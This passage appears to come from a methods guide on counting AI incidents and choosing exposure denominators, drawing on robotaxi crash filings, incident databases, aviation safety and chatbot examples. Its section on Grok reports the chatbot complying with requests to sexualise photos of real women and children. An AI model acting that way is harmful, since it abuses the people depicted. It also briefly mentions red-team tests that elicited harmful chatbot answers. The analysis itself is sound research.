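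The method fails if other drivers are more likely to hit robotaxis than ordinary cars, for example because robotaxis brake abruptly. The fleet's exposure would then look larger than it is, and the ratio would be too low. If other drivers hit robotaxis twice as often per mile as they hit ordinary cars, the corrected ratio would be 0.24. They would have to hit robotaxis about eight times as often to account for the whole difference. Abrupt braking could plausibly explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

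Jang looked for this bias by checking whether the cars had already stopped when they were hit. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars had stopped, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones, so there was no sign that robotaxis are hit more often because they are stopped more often. Abrupt braking could still be a cause, since a car that brakes hard may be hit before it stops. The finding is also mostly about Waymo, the largest operator. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45.

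For this calculation, Jang used the coded fields on where the cars made contact instead of the companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the contact points implied that the automated car did the striking, but a language model used to classify the written accounts gave the same answer in only 7 of them. Jang had instructed it to use the contact alone, but its answers still leaned towards the company's version of events.

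Tow counts can also mislead, because operators send a tow truck whenever an automated car can't go on driving itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor. A tow truck took only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Damage can't explain the difference, because more often the automated car is standing still and the other vehicle hits it.

If any tow makes a crash serious, reversing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the ratio for same-direction sideswipes is 2.2. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34. The serious tier of the federal reporting rule includes tow-aways, so anyone who uses that tier as a threshold should check whether the result holds without tow-aways.

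### Millions of images, one episode

The images Grok made are a good test of counting rules because they could count as anything from one incident to several million. In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photos of real people on request and post the results publicly. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the images showed children. X restricted the feature in January.

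| Unit | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 1 | Has this kind of failure happened, and does it need investigating? |
| Image | At least 1.8 million of women, or about 3 million in all, over 9 to 12 days | How much sexualised material did Grok publish? |
| Conversation | 1,526 of 50,041 in February and March 2026 | How often did a public conversation that produced an image produce abuse of this kind, after the restrictions? |
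| Requesting user | 839 in the same sample | How widespread is the abuse among users? |
| Victim | Unknown | How many people may need help or compensation? |

The image counts depend heavily on the definition. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualised and applied that share to all 4.6 million images from the period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It counted images of men and children as well as women, and swimwear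 was enough to qualify. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

None of these definitions required evidence that the person in the image was real or hadn't consented. The OECD monitor's entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still describes all three million images as non-consensual. Many certainly were, but the estimate doesn't show how many.

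Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came closer to counting the abuse itself. They sampled public conversations on X between February 19 and March 27, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A language model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, which is 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. The researchers dropped another 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available. If X had removed some of those images for being abusive, the true share would be higher.

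The difference between this 3% and the earlier 65% is not evidence that the restrictions worked. The 3% is a share of conversations and counts only those with an explicit request for an intimate picture of a real person. The 65% is a share of images and includes anyone in swimwear. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and say they can't tell whether the abuse became more or less common.

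The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. A platform deciding whom to ban would want to count users, but that count would be a misleading measure of harm.

The number of victims matters most to the people affected, but nobody knows it. Fontana and colleagues recorded about 1,820 targets, but they counted people once for each conversation they appeared in, and the two people named most often appeared in 28 conversations each. The number of images doesn't help much either, because images per victim vary widely. A Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 explicit images from one childhood photo, according to OECD's *Grok AI Used to Generate Explicit Images of Minor, Lawsuit Filed* (2026). Researchers had both figures for an older deepfake forum, where 43,000 videos depicted 3,800 people, or about 11 videos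 per person, but there is no good reason to expect the same ratio on X.

It is even uncertain which cases belong to the episode. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images of them, and *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) groups their case with other lawsuits over Grok's deepfakes. But Michigan Public (2026) reported that the person who made the images used neither Grok nor X. The lawsuit alleges that he used another company's app that ran on xAI's technology. The case should therefore be included in a count of harms involving xAI's models but not in a count of failures by Grok on X.

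### Signs of bad merging

An analyst who inherits someone else's count can often spot poor merging without rereading every document.

**The count follows press coverage.** The OECD monitor has at least ten records of the Grok episode dated between January 2 and February 3, 2026. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash* (2026) is dated January 7, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026) is dated January 8. A call for an investigation by Texas lawmakers has its own record, OECD's *Texas Lawmakers Demand Investigation into Grok AI for Generating Sexualized Images* (2026). Some of these records may describe new images as well as new articles, but they can't be ten separate episodes.

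Legal action can produce new records long after the harm. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026). Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the lawsuits belong with the existing incident. A collection that counted them as new incidents would show a rise in November, although Grok had made the images many months earlier. Comparing each record's date with the date of the harm usually reveals this error.

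**Some entries cover many events.** Phrases such as "thousands" or "more than a dozen" in a description are often a sign of this. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes" alongside records of single crashes. Counting the collection as one incident gives too low a total, and some of its crashes may also have their own records and be counted twice. Such entries are best kept in a separate table unless the sources identify the individual events.

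**Totals change after a clean-up.** If editors merge two names for the same company, that company's total can rise without any new incident. Retiring duplicate incidents lowers totals. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data. Keeping the download itself is safer still, because the analyst can then repeat the calculation on a later copy for incidents from the same years and trace any difference to particular records.

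## Estimating the failures that go unreported

Even after an analyst merges the duplicates, the list leaves out every failure that nobody reported. The missing failures also tend to differ from the recorded ones. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Our World in Data publishes the AI Incident Database's yearly totals as *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), and warns that undercounting is especially likely in regions with less media coverage.

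Analysts can sometimes estimate how many failures are missing from a count, but they need a second source of information about the same kind of failure. That source should not tend to miss the same failures as the first. A count can also be too high, because some recorded harms never happened or had nothing to do with AI.

### News counts against mandatory filings

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where news-based counts can be checked, because companies there must report collisions whether or not journalists notice them. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents with these filings month by month. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the filings had up to 22 collisions.

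The two series were only weakly correlated, although they would have risen and fallen together if journalists had covered a steady share of collisions. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months in either direction gave a statistically significant result.

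Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They classified the two series separately, and the two were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two classifications match perfectly, was 0.062.

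They give the period compared as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they calculated the percentages from 85, so there is a mistake somewhere. The agreement figure also makes the news data look slightly worse than they are. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months could never match because the filings never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months the two series agreed 13 times, which is still poor but better than the roughly eight expected by chance.

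The most worrying disagreement concerns Cruise, which suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the news-based measure of risk rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage. A regulator who relied on the news would have thought the danger was rising just after the cars were taken off the road.

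Some of the mismatch arises because the two series cover different events, not because of under-reporting. The news series includes events outside California, incidents involving Teslas, which need a human driver to supervise them, and an allegation that Tesla misrepresented what its software could do. The Californian series includes scratches too minor for newspapers to report. A cleaner test would measure what share of Californian collisions above some level of severity reached the database. The share would probably be small, since the state's file held 793 collisions and the database had 75 self-driving incidents of every kind.

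Abraham and colleagues then divided the news-based count by miles driven. They counted 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, a period with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, and they suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the trend was not statistically significant, since chance would produce one at least this strong about 27% of the time if the true rate were flat (p = 0.274). The mileage also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

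Reading the reports worked better than modelling the counts. Abraham and colleagues could use the articles alone to date Cruise's arrival as a major operator to mid-2022 and its departure to October 2023, both of which greatly affected the number of collisions. However, they already knew what had happened to Cruise. In a fairer test, experts would make such judgements as the reports come in.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

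Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the GitHub stars of eight open-source projects, including DeepFaceLab and FaceFusion, in place of miles. They halved the weight of each star every two years because old tools fall out of use. They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time, and counted any incidents above the prediction as extra risk.

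On this measure, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. Abraham and colleagues found a shift from low to high risk under every other setting they tried, but some settings moved its date to February 2022 or September 2021.

GitHub stars are a weak substitute for data on use. They show that programmers found a project interesting, but a programmer can star a project and never run it, and someone without a GitHub account can use it to make thousands of fakes. The eight projects also leave out commercial apps, which many fraudsters may prefer because they are easier to use. If actual use grows faster than stars, the model will misinterpret the difference as rising danger. Suppose incidents increase sixfold while stars triple and actual use grows tenfold. Incidents per star double, but incidents per use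 fall by 40%.

The opposite error is also possible. Between February and September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period studied. But when Abraham and colleagues divided the data into shorter periods, the adjusted risk for those months was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also risen. They leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

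Adjusting for publicity is also difficult. In the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). Searches can also rise because of a real incident, as presumably happened when fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. Adjusting for searches may therefore remove some of the real harm from the estimate.

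A model like this can also produce statistically significant results from very little data. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 with the three months after, and report that deepfake risk fell sharply (p = 0.002). The database was then gaining roughly one deepfake incident every three to five months, so the comparison probably involved one or two incidents, too few to be good evidence that the policy worked.

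### Allowing for late reports

Some incidents missing from a database will be added later. Analysts can estimate how many from past delays, a method called nowcasting. If 60% of incidents usually reach the database within three months, and it holds 30 from a month that ended three months ago, the final total for that month will probably be about 50.

Reporting delays vary widely, so an average can mislead. For self-driving cars the mean delay was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days. A few very late reports pulled up the mean. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day. *Whose Risks Count?*, which pools three databases covering all kinds of AI, gives a median of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date of its record, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days. Analysts should therefore estimate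 delays separately for each kind of harm.

The correction is largest for the latest months, which are usually the ones people care about most. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the deepfake count for the final month by up to five. When the multiplier is five, four out of every five incidents shown for that month are estimates.

Recent incidents also make reporting look faster than it is, because those with long reporting delays have not appeared yet. Nowcasting cannot account for harms that are never reported, because it only estimates incidents whose reports are still to come.

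### Surveys and insurance claims

Road-safety researchers have long had to estimate how many crashes the police never hear about, since drivers often settle minor ones between themselves. They can do this by asking a random sample of people about their recent crashes and whether the police recorded them. If those people describe 500 injury crashes and the police recorded 350 of them, the recording rate is 70%, so dividing the official total of injury crashes by 0.7 gives an estimate of the true total.

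Researchers need a separate correction for each level of severity, because people report serious crashes much more often than scrapes. A single average correction would make the estimate too high for serious crashes and too low for minor ones. Insurance claims are a useful check, since drivers sometimes claim for crashes that the police never heard about. But claims miss crashes that cost too little to claim for, and surveys depend on people's memories.

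NHTSA corrects for unreported crashes when it estimates what crashes cost the country, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses a similar correction.

Surveys could work for some AI harms as well, but they would be of little use for harms that victims can't recognise. People usually know if they have lost money to a scam, though they may not know whether the voice on the phone was cloned. They are much less likely to know that an algorithm rejected their job application.

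### Capture-recapture

Another method estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients are missing from disease registers. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites earlier studies of cancer registries in the United States and tuberculosis in Portugal.

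Suppose a hospital has a list of 60 incidents and an insurer has a list of 40, with 12 incidents on both. The hospital caught 12 of the insurer's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all the incidents that happened, its 60 are 30% of the total:

total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared incidents. Chapman's formula, a version of the method that works better for small counts, gives a total of 191, with a 95% confidence interval of about 118 to 265.

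The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two lists that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose 200 incidents happen and the press covers 100 of them. One database includes 60 of those 100 and another includes 40. If the two selections are independent, about 24 incidents will appear in both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100, which leaves out the 100 incidents that the press didn't cover. The estimate would be even lower if both databases were more likely to include the most famous cases, because the overlap would be larger.

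The main AI incident collections have this problem. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC rely primarily on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

Lists can also overlap too little. If one covered only Europe and the other mostly Asia, they would share few incidents and the estimate would be far too high. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If an analyst recognised only 8 of the 12 shared incidents in the example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

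Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying the recorded work of AI agents on a system that kept a complete count of their actions. Two ordinary logs also recorded the actions, but Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that both relied on, so they lost records at the same time. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs.

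Adding a record of how the agents left the system's data raised this to 269 of 277. About 40% of actions left no trace in that record, but it didn't depend on the software that kept failing. The 97% success rate is a little high because Theodoro had set aside 23 other runs for technical problems. Counting all of those as failures would lower it to just under 90%.

In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the extra record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true total fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so an analyst couldn't have told from the output that anything was wrong. The share was even lower, about 9%, when 5% of the entries in every log appeared twice.

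The best list to compare with a news-based list of AI incidents would be one that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or insurance claims. Both lists would need to cover the same kind of harm and include enough detail to match cases between them.

### The example of drug side effects

News-based counts of AI failures share four weaknesses with the voluntary side-effect reports that drug regulators have used for decades. After a medicine goes on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, but many don't. A report requires only a suspicion that the drug was responsible, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without any trouble. Reports can also surge after newspapers cover a possible danger, even if the side effect is no more common than before.

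Drug-safety analysts partly get around the missing denominator by comparing shares of reports. Suppose liver problems make up 5% of the reports about a new drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The ratio of five is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug is five times as likely to damage the liver. The drug may have few other side effects, or a newspaper story about liver damage could have prompted more reports of it. To find the actual rate, researchers use medical records, which show who took the drug as well as who became ill.

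Reports about chatbots could serve the same purpose. A cluster of self-harm cases would be a reason to examine a company's conversation logs, which could be used to count both the harmful replies and all relevant conversations. Mengesha and colleagues rank drug-safety registries with crash filings as the strongest kind of evidence. That ranking makes sense for a registry that follows every patient on a drug, but not for a collection of voluntary reports.

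### Harms that AI did not cause

Under-reporting is probably the larger error in most counts of AI failures, but some entries are wrongly included. A reporter may blame an algorithm for a clerk's mistake, or a politician may dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Paeth and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable in incident records.

The number of harms recorded in a database can be higher than the true number, as a study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues shows. They treat the recorded number as a hard lower bound, reasoning that the true number can't be smaller than what is already on record. But they used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching incidents for 2025, of which only six were about individual people. Three were safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give harmful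 answers, and three were composite stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The search gave a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, so nearly all of them must have come from the entries that were not individual cases.

The OECD monitor has similar entries. After researchers showed that AI tools could match voters in the US state of Georgia to their ballots, the monitor listed the demonstration as an incident in September 2026. The flaw was serious, but the entry doesn't mention anyone using it against a voter. The same week, the monitor also listed Iowa's decision on how to spend a settlement from Meta over earlier harm to teenagers.

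Screening removes many such entries. *Whose Risks Count?* used a language model to check each OECD entry for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it. The monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, but the study's final dataset has 6,129 incidents from it. Part of the drop comes from merging duplicates and removing events that the other databases already covered. The screening can't remove false allegations because the coding rules treat a harm alleged in a lawsuit as a reported harm.

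An analyst can correct for false entries by investigating a random sample. If 80% of the sample turn out to be genuine, the estimate becomes:

estimated harms = records × share that are genuine ÷ probability that someone reports a harm

If there are 200 records, 80% of them are genuine, and each harm has a 10% chance of being reported, the estimate is 200 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 1,600 harms, compared with 2,000 if every record were genuine.

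False entries also inflate capture-recapture estimates, because an invented event will usually appear on only one list. If 6 of the hospital's 60 incidents and 4 of the insurer's 40 were false, and none of these were among the 12 shared incidents, removing them would lower the estimate from 200 to 54 × 36 ÷ 12 = 162.

### What the yearly totals show

The most widely quoted yearly totals of AI incidents appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field that takes them from the AI Incident Database. The total stayed below 100 a year until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

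The total rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. This alone doesn't show how much the danger changed, because the totals don't measure how much use and reporting grew. The table assumes that the share of false entries didn't change.

| Change in use | Change in the probability of reporting | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Up 50% | None | Up 4% |
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
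| Doubled | Up 50% | Down 48% |
| Doubled | Down 30% | Up 11% |

There is some reason to think reporting did increase. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, who attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Atherton also says that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The totals can therefore be far too low in every year and still exaggerate the growth.

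Trends also differed by type of incident. According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. General interest in AI should raise reports in every category, so it can't fully explain these differences. Journalists may have switched subjects, or the harms themselves may have changed. A single yearly total hides these differences, so an analyst would do better to study scams and discrimination separately.

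Stanford HAI also cites the OECD monitor, which reached a record 435 incidents in January 2026, and notes that both collections show a sharp increase. Both depend on the news, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The monitor also has at least ten separate entries for that month's Grok scandal, so duplicates may account for some of the peak.

The same report includes a survey of companies, which doesn't rely on news coverage. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The total could still have fallen if the remaining organisations had more than five incidents each, because their share shrank from 28% to 21%. Stanford HAI nonetheless describes the change as an increase in incidents. The survey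 also left out China, and companies can report only the incidents they know about. It gives little support to the claim that AI incidents inside companies grew as fast as those in the news.

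## Choosing the exposure to divide by

After counting harms as well as they can, analysts need a denominator, and there are usually several candidates. A chatbot company can count users, conversations or messages, and a robotaxi company can count miles, trips or hours. Lin and colleagues advise analysts to start from their decision and work out which exposure it requires, instead of dividing by whatever figure is available.

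### The doubling test

A denominator is suitable if doubling it, with nothing else changed, would double expected harm. The failure rate then stays the same however much people use the system, so an analyst can fairly compare a small service with a large one. If harm would rise by only 10%, doubling the denominator would cut the rate by 45% without making the system any safer.

The answer depends on the harm as well as the quantity.

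| Quantity | Passes for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Robotaxi crashes on similar roads | Plane crashes, which mostly happen near the ground |
| Trips | Plane crashes | Car crashes, if some trips are much longer than others |
| Hours | Alarms missed by software that watches patients continuously | Robotaxi crashes, if the hours include time spent parked |
| Users | A leak that exposes every user's personal data | Harmful advice, if some people ask for advice far more often than others |
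| Conversations | Wrong answers in short, similar chats | Harm that builds up over months of contact with one person |
| Messages | Single abusive replies | Bad advice, if a new version spreads the same answer over more messages |
| Decisions | Unfair rejections by hiring software | Harm from a warning that the software should have given but didn't |
| Deployments | An update that breaks each installation once | Almost anything else, because one installation may serve ten people or ten million |

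Doubling here means twice as much of the same use. If a robotaxi company doubles its mileage by starting to drive at night, it has also changed the kind of driving, so a rise in crashes per mile wouldn't show that miles are the wrong denominator.

An analyst with detailed records can try the test on real data. If people who have twice as many conversations suffer about twice as much harm, conversations are a good denominator. If they suffer about as much harm as other people, users are a better one. But heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. For example, people in distress may talk to a chatbot more, and they would suffer more harm per conversation for reasons unrelated to how much they talk.

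Deployments are often the only thing anyone has counted, but a rate per deployment can rise just because each deployment is used more. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests in the United States, where nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police make. They instead used the share of jurisdictions with the technology, estimated at 25% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial service doubled. If all searches doubled and wrongful arrests rose in proportion, wrongful arrests per jurisdiction with the technology would rise by about 85%, even though the risk per search had not changed.

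Hiring software has the same problem. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, according to Santoro, so the number of companies can hardly grow. But the number of applicants whom AI rejects could still grow tenfold, and no regulator tracks that number.

### Flights, miles and hours

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) estimates that cruising takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight and landing takes up 1%. From 2016 to 2025, 10% of fatal accidents happened during cruising and 35% during landing. A longer flight mostly adds cruising, while a second flight adds another takeoff and landing. Boeing therefore divides accidents by departures, which it finds are more strongly correlated with accidents than flight hours, passenger miles or the number of planes in service.

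Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, reached a similar conclusion from the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006. Only one was cruising when the emergency began. The flights averaged 626 miles, compared with about 750 for all domestic jet flights. If risk grew with distance, long flights would have been over-represented. Barnett concludes that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is roughly three times as risky as flying nonstop, though the distance is almost the same. Fifteen flights is a small sample, but Boeing's worldwide figures for a later period support the same conclusion.

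Dividing deaths by miles favours airlines with long routes. Suppose every flight carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death for each passenger. An airline with only 500-mile flights would have 0.2 deaths per billion passenger miles, and one with only 2,500-mile flights would have 0.04. The second airline would look five times as safe, but a passenger would face the same risk on a flight with either.

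The choice of exposure can also change a trend. The table uses US airline figures from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents. The 2011 figures are preliminary.

| Accidents per | 2010 (29 accidents) | 2011 (31 accidents) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million miles | 0.0038 | 0.0040 | Up 6% |
| 100,000 flight hours | 0.163 | 0.175 | Up 7% |
| 100,000 departures | 0.301 | 0.342 | Up 14% |

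The increase per departure is twice the increase per hour because airlines made 6% fewer flights in 2011 but spent about as long in the air. Two extra accidents could easily be due to chance, so none of these increases is good evidence that flying became more dangerous.

Comparisons with driving are harder, because the risk of driving does grow with distance. *Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation* (Berezovski, 2026) measures risk per mile, per trip and per hour. McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk* reports the study's per-mile results as 1.1 deaths per 100 billion miles for airlines and 690 for cars and other light vehicles, which makes driving about 630 times as deadly per mile. Boeing helps fund the research centre behind the study, but the university says the company took no part in the study.

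That ratio doesn't apply to every journey. Sivak and Flannagan, whose work Perkins describes in *Science News*, found that driving about 18 km on interstate highways, the safest American roads, is as risky as taking a flight. If the risk of a nonstop flight is the same at any distance, driving 180 km is about ten times as risky as flying, and driving 1,800 km is about a hundred times as risky.

The two sides of a comparison also have to use the same units. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing criticise a widely quoted pair of older figures, 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road. The air figure is passenger deaths per passenger mile, but the road figure is all deaths per vehicle mile. A car carrying two people for a mile covers two passenger miles but only one vehicle mile, and the road deaths include people who weren't in a car. The road figure is also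 an average over all roads, while the drives that could be replaced by a flight are mostly on rural interstates.

### One comparison, two rankings

The same problem arises with chatbots. Suppose two services have the following records for one year.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Conversations | 10 million | 50 million |
| Harms | 100 | 200 |
| Harms per million users | 100 | 200 |
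| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 4 |

B causes twice as many harms per user as A but less than half as many per conversation. Both rankings are correct, and the doubling test helps to show which one will hold if people's habits change. If harm grows with the number of conversations and A's users start talking as much as B's, A will cause 500 harms a year and be worse than B on both measures. If harm depends only on the number of users, A will still cause 100.

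**A user** with one question needs the rate per conversation, which favours B. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child to use every day needs the rate per user, because the child may pick up the habits of the service's other users. Air passengers resemble the user with one question. According to Traveller's *Air travel safety*, airlines prefer to quote deaths per kilometre, but passengers want to know their chances on a particular flight. MIT News' *Study* comes closer to that, with a figure of one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022.

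**A regulator** needs both rates and the total. B's low rate per conversation suggests that its replies are relatively safe, and its high rate per user suggests that people are having too many conversations. Limiting the features that keep people talking might do more good than improving the replies. If B designed those features to increase use, dividing only by conversations would reward it for the extra exposure it created.

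**An insurer** needs the rate per unit it charges for and the average cost of a claim. If each harm costs $50,000, A's claims come to $5 per user and B's to $10. An insurer that set one price per user from A's record would lose money on B. It could instead charge per conversation, at 50 cents for A and 20 cents for B, if the companies reported the number of conversations honestly. An insurer may also want a different numerator. Barnett suggests that aircraft insurers might care most about planes lost or damaged beyond repair, whether or not anyone died.

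For air passengers, Barnett recommends measuring the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. This is the sum of the share of passengers killed on each flight, divided by the number of flights, so a crash that kills a fifth of those on board adds 0.2 to the sum. Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) puts this risk at about 1 in 6.5 million for large US domestic airlines from 1987 to 1996. Other measures are not close substitutes. Barnett compared yearly values over two decades and found that this risk had a correlation of 0.57 with deaths per passenger mile and 0.35 with fatal accidents per flight hour.

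### Three denominators for medical AI

Hospitals already record adverse events, but Santoro notes that no major regulator has settled on a way to turn them into rates for medical AI. He considers three denominators. The table applies them to an imaginary hospital where 20 patients are harmed in cases involving AI.

| Denominator | Amount | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Model output: any prediction, score or warning, even if nobody sees it | 2 million | 10 |
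| AI-assisted decision: a recommendation that a clinician responds to | 50,000 | 400 |
| Patient encounter: any encounter in which an AI system is active | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Santoro argues that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible, though he doesn't say who in each case. A rate per output directs attention to the developer, because it measures the model's performance regardless of what staff do with its results. A rate per decision brings in the clinician who accepted or overrode the advice. A rate per encounter puts the focus on the hospital, which chose to install the system and decided how staff would use it.

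Outputs are the easiest of the three to inflate. A hospital stay can involve hundreds of them, mostly in the background. If a developer made its software recalculate a patient's risk every 15 minutes instead of every 30, outputs would double and the incident rate would halve, with little or no change in care. Decisions do better on the doubling test, and hospitals could count them if electronic records flagged the ones that AI had informed, but most records don't yet do this.

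But when the software fails to give a doctor a warning it should have given, there is no recommendation to respond to, so a count of decisions leaves the case out. Encounters include those cases and are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but they give the same weight to an AI system that played a trivial role as to one that determined the treatment. A hospital could reasonably use decisions to judge the advice its staff receive, and encounters to look for missed warnings.

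### Denominators that mislead

The most common way to lower a rate without improving safety is padding, or adding low-risk use to the denominator. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 harms in a million conversations about health. The company then builds it into a spreadsheet program, where it has 9 million harmless conversations about formulas. The overall rate falls from 10 per million to 1 per million, but people asking about their health are no safer. Motorway driving can pad a car's record in the same way, which is one problem with Tesla's figures.

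Padding can be unintentional. Boeing's figures imply an average flight of 2.4 hours in 2025, compared with 2.0 hours for all flights since 1959. If the risk per departure stayed the same, the longer flights would lower the accident rate per hour by about 17%. The usual sign of padding is an overall rate that falls while the rate for each kind of use stays flat. A company can solve this problem by publishing separate rates for easy and difficult use, if it keeps the records.

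Another mistake is to count only users when other people are also at risk. According to Boeing, cargo jet accidents from 2016 to 2025 killed 16 people on board and 48 on the ground or in other aircraft. A rate based on the people on board would miss three-quarters of the deaths. Pedestrians hit by robotaxis and women whose faces appear in deepfakes may never have used the product. The analyst can divide harms to them by the amount of activity that creates the danger, such as miles driven or images made.

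Incidents can also be divided by population, which gives an ordinary person's chance of becoming a victim. Barnett objects to measuring air safety by deaths per million citizens because many citizens don't fly, but almost anyone can be the target of a deepfake. However, population barely changes from year to year, so the rate rises and falls with the raw count. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with voice-cloning fraud and call population a weak denominator.

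Averages can also hide a group at much higher risk. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 1.32 accidents per million flights worldwide in 2025. Africa's rate was 7.86, about six times as high, and the rate for turboprop planes there was 14.96, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues warn that treating all conversations alike may hide the risk to teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. If teenagers made up 5% of Service A's users and suffered half its harms, the service's average would still be 100 per million, but the rate would be 1,000 for teenagers and about 53 for everyone else.

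Analysts can look for groups hidden by an average rate by comparing the victims with the users. If half the victims are teenagers but only 5% of users are, the average rate is a poor guide for either teenagers or adults. Santoro wants medical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and the patient's path through treatment. Smaller groups will have fewer harms, so their rates will be less certain, but that is better than missing the difference between groups.

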